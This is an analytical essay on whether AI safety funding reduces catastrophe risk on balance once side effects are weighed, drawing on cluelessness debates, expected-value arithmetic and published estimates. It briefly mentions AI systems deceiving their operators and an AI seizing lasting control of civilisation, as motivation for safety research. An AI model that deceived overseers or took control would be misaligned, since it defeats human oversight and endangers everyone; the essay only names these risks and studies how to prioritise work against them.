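# Whether the Intended Effect of AI Safety Work on Catastrophe Risk Outweighs Its Side Effects

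## The question and the ideas it needs

AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Companies, foundations and private donors fund it, many because they expect it to make such a catastrophe less likely. The work also brings people and money into AI, produces techniques that help companies sell their products, and gives those companies a defense against critics who call them reckless. Some of these side effects may make a catastrophe more likely, and people who agree about the danger disagree about whether the intended benefit outweighs them.

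Take a donor who is deciding whether to give $1 million to a small group of AI safety researchers. The group studies how to tell when an AI system is deceiving the people who run it, and the donor hopes that its methods will one day stop a company from releasing a dangerous system. That is the purpose of the grant. It may also do the following:

- train young researchers who later take jobs building more capable AI;
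- let an AI company that works with the group look more responsible than it is;
- draw talented people away from other work, perhaps from a better safety project;
- change events in ways that nobody has thought of.

Some side effects could be good. For example, a good paper from the group might persuade other researchers to take up the problem. But the worrying ones have precedents. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) collects several. The best known is that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies now building the most capable systems. Schmied puts the chance that the field has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", but adds that he has no properly considered view.

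Many donors may soon face this choice. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged shares that would be worth about $37.8 billion if the company went public at the assumed valuation, according to figures in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the write-up of an essay competition. That is nearly ten times what the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has given away in total, and some of it will probably go to AI safety.

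### Effects, stakes and expected value

The *direct effect* of the grant, written d, is the change the donor intends in the probability of AI catastrophe. It is positive when the probability falls. Every other consequence is a *side effect*, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Many side effects also affect the probability of catastrophe. For example, a trainee who leaves to build more powerful models may bring a dangerous system closer. Each side effect of this kind is written s and follows the same sign rule, so s is negative when the side effect makes catastrophe more likely.

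"Side effect" has a wider meaning here than some philosophers give it. In a 2020 talk, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished knock-on effects, which follow from the intended result, from side effects, which come about by another route. If a programme keeps children in school, their extra schooling may make the country richer later, which is a knock-on effect. If foreign charities pay for clinics, the government may face less pressure to provide its own, which is a side effect. The grant could have both. If the group's methods work, they may also make AI systems more reliable and so more profitable, which would be a knock-on effect in Greaves's sense, while the trainee's change of job would be a side effect. The route makes no difference to the donor's calculation, so the wider term covers both.

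A *probability shift* is an absolute change, measured in percentage points, and people often confuse it with a relative one. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. That 1% is a relative change. The absolute shift is 1% of 0.1%, or 0.001 percentage points, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives as a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A fall from 10% to 9.999% is the same absolute shift, but it removes only one ten-thousandth of the risk. Removing 1% of a 10% risk would produce an absolute shift a hundred times larger. A donor who hears that spending cut the risk by 1% therefore learns very little unless she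 also knows what the risk was.

The *stakes*, V, are the difference in value between a future without the catastrophe and one with it. Some people doubt that V is positive because they fear that a long human future would contain more suffering than happiness. That dispute is separate from the question about the grant, which arises even for someone who is sure that averting an AI catastrophe would be very good. V is therefore taken to be positive and very large throughout.

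*Expected value* puts these pieces together. To find the expected value of an act, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. What matters for the donor is how the expected value of giving compares with that of not giving, and the part of the difference that runs through the probability of catastrophe is

(d + s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) × V.

A full account would add side effects unrelated to catastrophe, such as useful software, and subtract whatever good the $1 million could have done elsewhere.

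Some invented numbers illustrate the formula. A million dollars is a thousandth of a billion, so a proportional share of Greaves and MacAskill's estimate gives d = 10 in a billion. Let V be eight billion lives, roughly the number of people alive today (people who stress the size of the future would call this far too low). The direct effect alone is then worth 80 lives in expectation. Now suppose that trainees who move to capability work contribute −4 in a billion, that the respectability the group gives a company contributes −3, and that newcomers inspired by its papers contribute +2. The total is 5 in a billion, or 40 lives, and the grant still looks good. But nobody has data that would distinguish −4 from −10 for the trainees, and with −10 the total becomes −1 in a billion, an expected loss of eight lives.

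Expected value also differs from the chance of doing good. Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who puts the odds that one's actions turn out well at "worse than 51/49" but still calls AI safety "a great cause to work in". These opinions are compatible because even a small edge can matter when the stakes are high. If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, a 51% chance of the good one gives a positive expected value equal to 2% of its size. But if the bad outcomes are just 5% larger than the good ones, the expected value is negative at the same odds.

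### Simple and complex cluelessness

Any act has consequences that nobody can trace, and philosophers use "cluelessness" for the worry that we therefore cannot tell which acts are better. Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that this worry is harmless in some cases and serious in others. If it were equally serious everywhere, it would have no particular bearing on AI safety.

In her harmless case, called *simple cluelessness*, a person stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, and they in turn delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few seconds' delay is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that follows from that child's life is then a consequence of stopping to help, and it will almost certainly matter more than the old lady's safe crossing. The helper cannot know whether these remote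 effects will be good or bad, but she has no more reason to expect one than the other. For any story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. The two stories get equal probabilities and cancel out in the expected value, so she can decide based on the effects she foresees.

The serious case is a large donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators ranked it highly, Greaves wrote, on a calculation that counted the deaths it averted among children under five. But saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, directly and through its influence on how many children parents choose to have, and the change carries on through later generations. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be harmful and serious arguments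 that it would be beneficial. Those arguments are not twins. They rest on different evidence, and nothing makes them equally strong. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*, and gives three conditions for it. For two acts A and B:

1. there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of B;
2. there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of B would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of A;
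3. it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

"Unforeseeable" is a slightly odd word for effects that people can name and argue about, but nobody can foresee their net effect.

The safety grant appears to meet all three conditions. The group may start a line of research that others carry much further than the grant paid for, which counts in the grant's favour. The trainees who leave and the company that gains in reputation count against it. A less familiar worry is that the project could do harm by succeeding. A contributor to *Quotes*, a collection of recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety, distinguishes safety problems that leaders can see from problems that are obscure or hard to understand. The contributor argues that companies and governments are unlikely to deploy a system while a problem they can see remains open. Solving that problem may lead them to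 deploy sooner, leaving less time to work on the problems they cannot see.

We can apply the test of the twin stories to the trainee. In one story, the grant gives her the skills to speed up an AI company's research. In the other, she might have gone straight to the company if no safety job had been on offer. How likely the second story is depends on her motives and on who else was hiring, and there is no reason to expect it to match the first exactly. The donor has to weigh the two with very little evidence.

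Greaves is tentative about how much follows from this. She points out that ordinary decisions also meet her three conditions, including which degree to take, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine, and that most people make them without much distress. Charitable donors may therefore make too much of their unease, or the conditions may miss its real source. Lok Lam Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If he is right, the donor's difficulty remains and the person at the kerb shares it.

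In the 2020 talk, Greaves leaned toward treating complex cluelessness as a reason to work on the far future. She said that most of the expected value of bednets lies in their remote effects, and that she could not guess whether those effects would be good or bad. A donor might therefore do better to aim at the far future and look for projects whose remote effects are easier to predict. Her examples included reducing the chance of premature human extinction. The question here is whether AI safety work is such a project.

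### The claim and the objection

A safety grant aims to make a catastrophe less likely. The disputed claim is that V is so large that even a small d makes the grant worth a great deal, and that the side effects are too small, or too evenly balanced between good and bad, to outweigh that benefit.

The objection is that realistic values of d are tiny, and that the side effects on the same probability may be about as large and in the opposite direction. Since V multiplies every term in the brackets, the donor cannot use the size of the stakes to work out whether the total in the brackets is positive.

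There are four main positions in this disagreement. Greaves and MacAskill defend the claim. They argue that people who try to make AI safer are more likely to succeed than to make it more dangerous, and that with so much at stake, this is enough to decide the matter. Others accept their arithmetic but apply it to the side effects as well. They think the answer depends on estimates of d and of each s, so a donor who has estimated only d can't yet tell whether the work reduces risk overall.

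The third position is that nobody can add up all the effects. DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also titled *Cluelessness*, argues that our grasp of an act's total consequences is too coarse to support any comparison, so concern for everyone's good, however distant, gives us no reason to make the grant rather than keep the money. The argument has drawn many replies but no agreed answer so far. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report on a competition for critiques of it that attracted 76 essays in August 2026. The three judges saw promise in the winning entries but did not significantly change their minds. Because DiGiovanni was one of the judges, this is weaker evidence for the argument than it would otherwise be.

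The remaining position is that the donor can choose well without adding up all the consequences. In one version, called bracketing, she sets aside the consequences she is clueless about and decides based on the rest. Bracketing could still lead her away from AI safety if the lower probability of catastrophe is among the consequences she has to set aside.

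## The case that the intended effect is large enough to decide

People often act confidently on a large and obvious benefit, although they have no idea how their act will change the distant future. Defenders of safety work think a grant like the donor's deserves similar confidence. The economist Tyler Cowen made the general argument, without AI in mind, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006). He was defending consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts mainly by their consequences, against the philosopher James Lenman's objection that we know far too little about consequences to do so.

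### Lenman's dog and Cowen's bomber

Lenman asks us to imagine choosing between two French beaches for the D-Day landings. One is probably much better for defeating Hitler, but we have no idea which. We do know that landing at beach A will break a dog's leg and landing at beach B will hurt no dog. If only consequences count, and the military consequences favour neither beach as far as we can tell, then we should choose beach B to spare the dog. Lenman finds this hard to accept. The leg is tiny beside the difference the choice will make to the war, and not knowing which beach is better does not make the leg more important.

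Cowen traces this reaction to what he calls the Principle of Roughness. When two options differ in complicated ways, we may judge them roughly equal, and a small improvement to one need not change that judgment. Someone who ranks Mozart and Beethoven about level need not put Beethoven ahead after learning that he wrote one more lovely two-minute piano piece. Cowen reports this intuition without defending it. He emphasizes that it discounts only small differences. Fifty new Beethoven symphonies as good as the Fifth would put Beethoven ahead, and if landing at beach A meant killing a hundred civilians, that would be enough to decide against landing there.

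Cowen's main example is a suicide bomber trying to detonate a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. Stopping the bomber will change who is born in later generations, and one of those people may be another Hitler. Cowen argues that we should stop the bomber anyway. For most people, the millions of lives are reason enough, but he gives two more reasons. The explosion would probably also make the longer future worse, by emboldening other terrorists and perhaps starting a general collapse, and he sees no new chance of a good outcome that would offset this. There is also some chance that humanity has little time left whatever we do, perhaps because an asteroid is coming. If effects beyond the short run are truly incalculable, the possibility that there is only a short run should decide in favor of stopping the bomber.

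In the bomber case, we know a lot about a large effect. A safety grant is closer to another of Cowen's cases, in which we know very little about a large effect. In this version of the two-beach example, beach A is better if a windstorm comes. Windstorms are rare at that time of year, and without one we still have no idea which beach to prefer. Cowen thinks we should choose beach A, all else being equal. He also imagines a smallpox attack on a million children, for which doctors have two experimental remedies. Each remedy might cure anywhere from none of the children to all of them, but one looks slightly more promising. Cowen thinks the doctors should use that one, and that the enormous range of possible results does not weaken their reason to do so.

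Cowen calls his conclusion "big event consequentialism". He argues that we should pursue good consequences and pay special attention to the very large ones, because only these stand out above our uncertainty about the long run. Human extinction caused by AI would be about as large as an event could be, so even a small chance of preventing it looks like a strong candidate for that attention.

### A trillion lives per hundred dollars

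In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion would shift the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, or one in a trillion for every $100. To value this shift, they multiply it by the number of people they expect to live in the future. Because nobody knows that number, they use three estimates of it.

Their main figure for the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴, which they consider the lowest reasonable estimate. Nearly all of it comes from small probabilities of enormous futures, such as those in which people settle other planets or computers host conscious minds. For readers who distrust such scenarios, they also use 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The 10¹⁴ figure assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives in each century. They then make the same calculation for asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness. The table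 shows the number of lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 spent.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses bednet distribution, which saves about 0.025 lives per $100, as its benchmark for doing good in the near future. If only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, AI safety is the only item in the paper's table that saves more lives per dollar than bednets, by a factor of 4,000.

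It is also the item with the least evidence. For asteroids, Greaves and MacAskill could start from the cost and results of a NASA survey. For AI, they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on cost-effectiveness. They set the risk at 0.1%, well below expert opinion, which they put at 1–10%, citing a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%. The other half of the calculation, that $1 billion would avert 1% of the catastrophes, is their own estimate.

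Greaves and MacAskill also argue that a grant's effects can last longer than a few decades, even though most of what we do to the world fades or gets lost among other influences. Their reason is that some conditions, once the world is in them, tend to last. Extinction is the clearest example. An AI system that had taken control of civilisation might also keep it indefinitely, and so might a dictator who used AI to prevent every rebellion. If the world may settle into one of these conditions fairly soon, changing the probability that it does so has effects that last as long as the condition would.

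The argument can hold despite very large errors in d. Suppose the donor learns that her grant's net effect on the probability of catastrophe is only one four-thousandth of what she intended. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the grant would still do as much good as bednets. With 10²⁴, one part in 40 trillion would be enough. Greaves and MacAskill could make the case fail only by combining the smallest future population with a catastrophe risk of 0.001% and supposing that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, which gives 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination unreasonable, and doubt that even someone who works with a range of probabilities should include it. All these margins require the grant to reduce the risk on balance.

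Greaves and MacAskill think a donor with $1 million can expect to achieve roughly a proportional share of what $1 billion would. If anything, they expect returns to diminish, since sensible funders pay for the best opportunities first. But they wrote when only one major foundation focused on AI safety, spending under $30 million a year, and they describe this neglect as crucial to their argument. If even a modest part of the $37.8 billion that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged reaches the field, the next $1 million will probably achieve less than Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply.

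The other qualification is that their estimate is for "carefully targeted" spending. They need only show that society has at least one excellent way to improve the far future, and they point out that society could also pay for research into which ways are best, or invest the money until a good one appears. This makes their general thesis hard to refute but doesn't help the donor much, because she wants to know about one group of researchers, and her grant could be a bad one even if there is a good one somewhere else.

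### Why success should be likelier than backfire

Greaves and MacAskill consider whether the whole calculation might have the wrong sign. They accept that remote effects plausibly cancel in everyday choices, but say a safety grant is different because people make it to produce a particular remote effect. They argue that, despite severe uncertainty, it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that success is no more likely than the opposite.

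They offer little argument for this except that the money is meant to bring success. A fuller defence came from a forum exchange in October 2021. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks…*, MichaelStJules (2021) wrote about s-risks, which are risks of astronomical suffering and might be worse than extinction. His main opponent was an AI safety researcher posting as steve2152, who disclosed a conflict of interest. Much of what the two said applies equally to extinction.

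Steve2152 compared safety research to preparing for an unfamiliar board game. Two equally skilled teams each receive the rulebook an hour before play. One team studies it and rehearses situations, while the other throws it away. The first team gets no feedback as it prepares, and some of its ideas may be bad, but he would still bet on that team because its planning only has to be better than no planning. He argued that, in the same way, working out what would happen if a cosmic ray flipped one bit in an AI system's memory is better in expectation than having nobody consider the question.

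He also proposed a rule for dealing with side effects. Any project might do harm, so the mere possibility of harm is not a reason to stop. A firefighter with a hose does not hold back just because nobody can say what will happen if the wall gets wet. Steve2152 would therefore go ahead with a project that has a clear and strong benefit unless someone could point to "a comparably clear and specific and strong downside risk". The people responsible have to look hard for such a risk in each project. He objected to general despair about whether safety research ever helps, but he welcomed asking what harm "project #732" in particular might do.

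MichaelStJules thought that one could often identify quite specific harms. For example, some researchers try to teach AI systems what humans value. A system that learns this also learns what humans most want to avoid, and an error or a hostile party might make the system pursue those outcomes. He also reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, judged every AI-related project he investigated to be "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive", so he mostly funded general things such as the training of new researchers. Steve2152 replied that he would expect more mixed cases in AI governance, where Muehlhauser mainly worked, than in technical research.

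By the end, Steve2152 and MichaelStJules disagreed about how much technical work might do harm. Steve2152 distinguished publications that help on some plausible views and do no harm on any from publications that help on some views and do harm on others. He put most technical work in the first group and suspected that MichaelStJules put almost all of it in the second, but neither had counted. Another participant warned that people who have made AI safety their career, himself included, are probably biased towards believing that the work does good, which is a reason to have someone outside the field do the count.

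The board game analogy supports the claim that trying to solve a problem beats ignoring it, which seems right about the direct effect. But it leaves out most of the side effects, because the team's hour of study affects only that team's play. To resemble the donor's grant, the game would have to let opponents use the team's notes and start earlier if the players felt well prepared. Whether studying was still a good idea would then depend on who gained most from the notes and the early start.

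The firefighter's rule is a sensible defence against vague worries, but the donor can now name the trainees who may leave to build more capable systems and the company that may gain in reputation. Under the rule, she should compare these harms with the benefit, which she was already trying to do. The rule may also bias that comparison towards the benefit. Grant applicants describe the intended benefit in detail, but usually nobody has been paid to describe the harms, so a harm can look less clear and specific because less work has gone into describing it.

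### The defenders of August 2026

Essays in the August 2026 forum debate on cluelessness made the defence in more general terms. In one of them, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, the philosopher Richard Y Chappell (2026) separates the consequences we can see from those we know nothing about. If we know nothing about the remote consequences of saving a child, they give us no reason for or against saving the child, so we should act on the reason we can see. Saving the child then has an expected value of one life, however little we know about the next thousand years.

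Chappell adds a principle he calls Value Correlation, which is that acts that look good in the short run are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. He admits many exceptions, but he thinks it is absurd to regard a nuclear war as equally likely to turn out well or badly for the world. He thinks we should be more confident that this is absurd than we are of any philosophical argument for cluelessness. A critic imagined an "Anti-Richard" who judges that starting a nuclear war would be good on balance, and asked why anyone should trust one of them over the other. Chappell answered that no general procedure can settle this, and that we have to look at what each of them claims and judge which is more credible.

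This reply seems adequate for nuclear war, where the visible harm is vast and the stories about later benefits have little support. It is less useful to the donor. Value Correlation gives her a reason to think that an AI catastrophe would be bad in the long run as well as the short run, but hardly anyone in this dispute denies that. She needs to know whether the grant makes a catastrophe less likely, and she can see reasons on both sides. Chappell says that where known considerations conflict, the expected value is a "judgment call". He regards this as an ordinary difficulty that further inquiry may reduce, and he objects to people who conclude in advance that no inquiry could. That gives the donor a reason to keep investigating, but it doesn't settle whether the grant reduces the risk.

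In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West suggests how a person might know when to stop looking for reasons that would reverse her verdict. He uses the example of a chess player who is about to win a pawn with a bishop until someone notices that the move is a blunder. West argues that the player should then expect to find more reasons that reverse the verdict, and that we can estimate how many. Chess engines use such an estimate to decide when to stop searching and play the best move found so far. If the rate at which a person discovers these reasons falls low enough, she can become very confident that one act is better than another, at least according to her own model.

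The donor could try this by recording each new consideration that changes her view of whether the grant does more good than harm, and seeing whether such considerations become rarer. But unlike a chess engine, she doesn't have the complete rules of the game, and she can't check her choices against thousands of results. She might stop finding new considerations because she has found everything important, or because she and her friends all think about AI in the same way.

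Other defenders looked for a single pair of acts that anyone could rank by their consequences. In the discussion thread that Tremlett (2026) opened for *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, Vasco Grilo imagined a hundred researchers who study how to compare the effects of different acts, and compared giving them $10 million with killing them. DiGiovanni agreed that one should prefer the grant all things considered, but denied that its total consequences gave any reason to prefer it. We have other grounds for not killing people. Cowen likewise notes that our duties also require us to stop his bomber, though he maintains that the consequences would be sufficient without them. A reader who is certain that the bomber should be stopped can't easily tell how much of that certainty comes from the consequences. No comparable duty applies to funding AI safety. DiGiovanni made nearly this point about choosing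 between preventing misaligned AI and studying an irrelevant branch of philosophy, saying that preventing misaligned AI looks clearly better only if its consequences are.

Matt Wahl's argument in the same thread is more awkward for supporters of AI safety. He compared giving a tenth of his income to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands cash to very poor people, with spending it on a nice holiday. The money would do far more for the poor than for him, and he could find no plausible probabilities for the side effects that would reverse the ranking. Economic growth in the recipients' country might lead to a world war, for example, but he thought this much too unlikely to matter. So he agrees with steve2152 that a clear benefit can outweigh remote worries. But he concluded that he should favour near-term projects, because those are the ones that seem to him clearly good on balance. Jim Buhler objected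 that even the cash gift might increase the suffering of farmed animals or slightly hasten dangerous AI. If Wahl is right and Buhler is wrong, the principle that large and clear benefits should decide may direct the donor's million to something other than AI safety.

### Likelier is not enough

Suppose we grant Greaves and MacAskill that a safety project is more likely to succeed than to backfire. Let it succeed with probability p and lower the risk of catastrophe by an amount a, and let it backfire with probability q and raise the risk by b. The expected fall in risk is

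pa − qb,

which is positive only if b/a is smaller than p/q. An act with 51/49 odds of doing good fails this test, as we saw, once the bad outcomes are 5% larger than the good ones.

Sometimes there is good reason to think that a and b are about equal. If the donor's group develops a test for deception, a working test may stop a company from releasing a dangerous system, and a faulty one may lead the company to release it. The same catastrophe is at stake in both cases, so the main question is which is more probable, and there is decent reason to expect competent researchers who check their work to help more often than not. But the effect of the trainee who goes on to speed up a company's research isn't matched by an opposite effect of similar size. Her effect depends on how fast AI was already advancing and how much her new employer needs her, and it has no fixed relation to how well the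 test works.

Greaves and MacAskill expect $1 billion to avert 1% of catastrophes, and they calculate the fall in total risk directly from that figure, without deducting any catastrophes that the money causes in futures that would otherwise have been safe. At a risk of 0.1%, there are 999 safe futures for every catastrophic one. Turning about one safe future in 100,000 into a catastrophe would therefore cancel the benefit of averting 1% of catastrophes.

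The cautious assumption of a 0.1% risk keeps the estimated benefit small, but it also means very little harm is needed to offset it. If the risk is 10%, the spending would have to ruin about one safe future in 900 to cancel the benefit. People who think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely therefore have a better case for safety work than the one Greaves and MacAskill present, provided the 1% figure is right.

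### From the bomber to the grant

In Cowen's example, nobody doubts that stopping the bomber prevents the explosion, and the uncertainty is about what happens after the city is saved. The donor is uncertain whether her money would help prevent the catastrophe in the first place. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, her $1 million buys a 1-in-100-million chance of averting a catastrophe, and the side effects she worries about change the probability of that same catastrophe.

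We can alter the bomber case to match. Suppose the city can hire one more guard, who has a one in 100 million chance of being the person who catches the bomber. Hiring him also changes the other guards' shifts, makes the mayor a little more relaxed about security, and takes up the time of an experienced officer who has to train him. The explosion would be as terrible as before, but hiring the guard would no longer be obviously right, because the changes to everyone else's behaviour might easily alter the chance of an explosion by more than one in 100 million. Cowen's asteroid argument does not help either, because it lets us ignore the incalculable distant future, and the guard would affect the mayor before the bomb went off.

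The windstorm seems closer to the grant because it also involves a small chance of making a very large difference. But Cowen's answer there assumes that everything else is equal. We seldom know that in a complicated choice, and when we don't, his own Principle of Roughness applies. If the direct effect is 10 in a billion and the side effects might be 4 or 10 in a billion, the direct effect is more like the two-minute piano piece than the fifty symphonies. It would be large enough to decide if we knew the side effects were much smaller than d. That may well be true of a short technical analysis, such as the one about the flipped bit, but it is harder to believe of a grant that trains a dozen people and ties them to an AI company.

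Cowen was much more confident about ends than about means. He compared choosing a policy to betting on a slightly crooked roulette wheel that lands on two more often than it should. Two is the best bet, even though it will usually lose. He also imagined someone whose political view has a 2% chance of being correct when each rival view has 1.5%, and who would bring about the early end of civilisation if one of the rivals were correct instead. That person holds the best view available but should still be humble about it. Preventing an AI catastrophe is the kind of end Cowen wanted people to pursue, but the donor's grant is a means, and he recommended that our attachment to means be "tentative, highly uncertain, and radically contingent".

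## The case that high stakes enlarge the side effects too

Suppose the bomber's city had ten times as many people. Hiring the extra guard would do ten times as much good if it lowered the chance of an explosion, and ten times as much harm if it raised that chance. The mayor can use the population to judge how much the decision matters, but not whether to hire the guard. People who hold the second position think the size of the future is just as little help to the donor in deciding what to do.

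### How the stakes drop out

Write S for the sum of all the side effects on the probability of catastrophe, s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ. The part of the grant's value that runs through that probability is

(d + S) × V.

Since V is positive, this product has the same sign as d + S. The direct effect contributes dV and the side effects contribute SV, so their ratio is d/S, whatever the value of V. For example, if the side effects undo half of the direct effect when V is eight billion lives, they also undo half of it when V is a trillion trillion.

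High stakes do outweigh some things. If N stands for the grant's other costs and benefits, which don't depend on whether a catastrophe happens, the full value is

(d + S) × V + N.

As V grows, N matters less and less, unless d + S is extraordinarily close to zero.

We can put the donor's invented numbers into this formula. Her direct effect was 10 in a billion, a proportional share of the estimate in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. The side effects came to −5 in a billion, or −11 in a billion in the harsher version, where the trainees who left did more damage. The table converts both versions into lives, using the lowest and highest of the paper's three estimates of the expected number of future lives. A quadrillion is 10¹⁵.

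| | V = 10¹⁴ lives | V = 10²⁴ lives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1 million | 10 quadrillion |
| Milder side effects | −500,000 | −5 quadrillion |
| Total with milder side effects | 500,000 | 5 quadrillion |
| Harsher side effects | −1.1 million | −11 quadrillion |
| Total with harsher side effects | −100,000 | −1 quadrillion |
| $1 million of bednets, near-term lives only | 250 | 250 |

The future in the right-hand column is ten billion times larger. Relative to the milder total, the effect of the bednets falls from one part in 2,000 to one part in 20 trillion. But the milder side effects still cancel half of the direct effect, and the harsher ones still exceed it by a tenth. A donor who believes in an enormous future therefore has no more reason to expect d + S to be positive, but she does have more reason to find out its sign before she gives.

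None of this shows that the side effects are large. If S is a hundredth of d, the direct effect outweighs them at any value of V. But the donor can't show that the direct effect is larger by pointing to the size of the future, so she needs evidence about d and S themselves.

V cancels only because the side effects bear on the same catastrophe. If the group's work leads to an AI accident that kills a thousand people, that harm belongs in N, and a large enough V will outweigh it. But a large V may not outweigh a side effect on another risk of similar gravity. As a possible example, the forum post *Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* points out that preventing human extinction lengthens the time in which humans could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Anyone who takes this seriously needs another term in the formula, and a larger future enlarges that term as well.

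### Bednets, breakfast and the far future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an existential catastrophe would destroy so much expected value that reducing the risk of one should be our main priority when we act out of impartial concern for humanity. Some readers took this as a reason to fund charities that work on specific risks. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't single out those charities.

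Beckstead distinguishes the proximate benefits of a good act, such as curing a child's blindness, from trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how history unfolds, such as the writing of the US Constitution. Preventing extinction would be an extreme trajectory change, but better education or political institutions might produce others, including some that nobody can predict. Beckstead writes that the size of the future really shows that long-term consequences far outweigh short-term ones, not counting any long-term consequences of the short-term ones. Bostrom agreed that his own principle did not favour direct methods. He told Beckstead that whether direct or indirect means reduce the risk best is "an altogether separate question".

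Beckstead's qualification about further consequences applies to the bottom row of the table. The figure of 250 lives leaves out any effect bednets have on the far future, as Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge. They think it possible, though unlikely, that bednets are the best way to improve the far future. When V is 10¹⁴, if $1 million of bednets changes the probability of catastrophe by 2.5 in a trillion, in either direction, that change matters as much as the 250 children the bednets save. When V is 10²⁴, a change of 2.5 in 10²² is enough.

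The same reasoning applies to very small decisions. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) describes a "many levers" argument, on which economic growth, population, education and social norms all make some difference to the long-run future, and nearly everything we do affects at least one of them. An expensive breakfast slightly lowers growth by leaving less money to save, and a nutritious one slightly raises it by improving the morning's work. With 10³⁰ lives at stake, even these effects could matter more than how the breakfast tastes.

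Greaves and Tarsney find the argument "suggestive but inconclusive". If the best spending on catastrophic risk is only ten or a hundred times better than bednets, a breakfast's faint influence on that risk probably matters less than the pleasure of eating it. If it is more than ten billion times better, the faint influence may matter more. They also doubt that we know whether some of these influences raise or lower the risk. In one economic model, faster growth shortens a dangerous period in history, but they point out that it could also bring powerful AI sooner, before the governments and companies in charge of it have acquired better values.

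### Tomasik's razor-thin exactness

If every act has some effect on the far future, it is hard to see how one use of money could be astronomically more important than another. Tomasik (2014) developed this into a general argument in *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness*. He was responding to claims that, for example, work on the far future is 10³⁰ times more important than work on present problems.

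Suppose one charity changes the probability of catastrophe by x and another changes it by y. When V is large enough to outweigh everything else, the ratio of their values is x/y. For that ratio to be 10³⁰, y must be almost exactly zero, which would take "razor-thin exactness." Tomasik uses "expected value" to mean the estimate someone would reach after studying a charity for many years. A novice may reasonably estimate zero for a charity she knows nothing about, but years of study would turn up many considerations for and against it, and they would almost never cancel exactly. He adds that it would take a miracle for $5 million spent on a seemingly worthless charity to have less effect on what we care about than $1 given to the best one.

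This shows that y is unlikely to be zero, but y could still be a tenth of x or a billionth of it. Tomasik offers several more arguments that the gap is modest, though he calls them individually weak. He suspects that many charities differ by a factor of 10 to 100 at most, and that those within one field usually differ by a factor of less than 5.

The first of these arguments is that a charity has many effects and is unlikely to be equally outstanding at all of them. Tomasik gives an example with four dimensions. On the main one, charity A scores 1,000 per dollar and charity B scores 1. On the other three, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The overall ratio is

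(1,000 + 10 + 40 − 20) / (1 + 0.5 + 6.5 − 1) = 1,030 / 7 ≈ 147,

so a 1,000-fold lead has become a 147-fold one.

Nearly all of the shrinkage comes from B, whose side effects raise its score from 1 to 7, while A's raise its score by only 3%. If the donor's grant resembled charity A, its direct effect would determine whether it was worth making, even though its lead over other charities was smaller than it looked. A would be harmful only if its −20 were instead below −1,050. Tomasik's example therefore gives the donor no reason to expect harm. It may even reassure her a little, because a project that is exceptional at its main task need not have exceptionally large side effects. But that reassurance depends on A's direct effect being 1,000, and she has no such measurement for her grant.

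Tomasik's argument is about the size of a charity's effects, not whether they are good or bad. In a comment eight years later, he said that readers sometimes forget this, and that he expects many charities to do harm on balance. He also said that the argument is weaker if we can identify in advance a small group of people, not already very well known, who will have far more influence on the future than everyone else. An AI safety funder may believe something close to this about the researchers and executives at a few AI companies. She can then expect work near those people to have unusually large effects, including side effects, since people whose training she funds may end up working for them.

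### Replaceable money and people who move

Tomasik argues from replaceability that an excellent charity will often find money without our help. He compares looking for one to looking for an underpriced share, although he admits that charity markets are much less efficient than financial ones and that donors with unusual values may find more bargains. His main example was AI safety. In 2014 he guessed that technical work on controlling advanced AI received about $1 million a year, so the returns to further work looked enormous. But he expected that, if the problem was real, it would become a recognised part of computer science, and the early research would then be a tiny share of the total. In 2017 he noted that this had largely come true.

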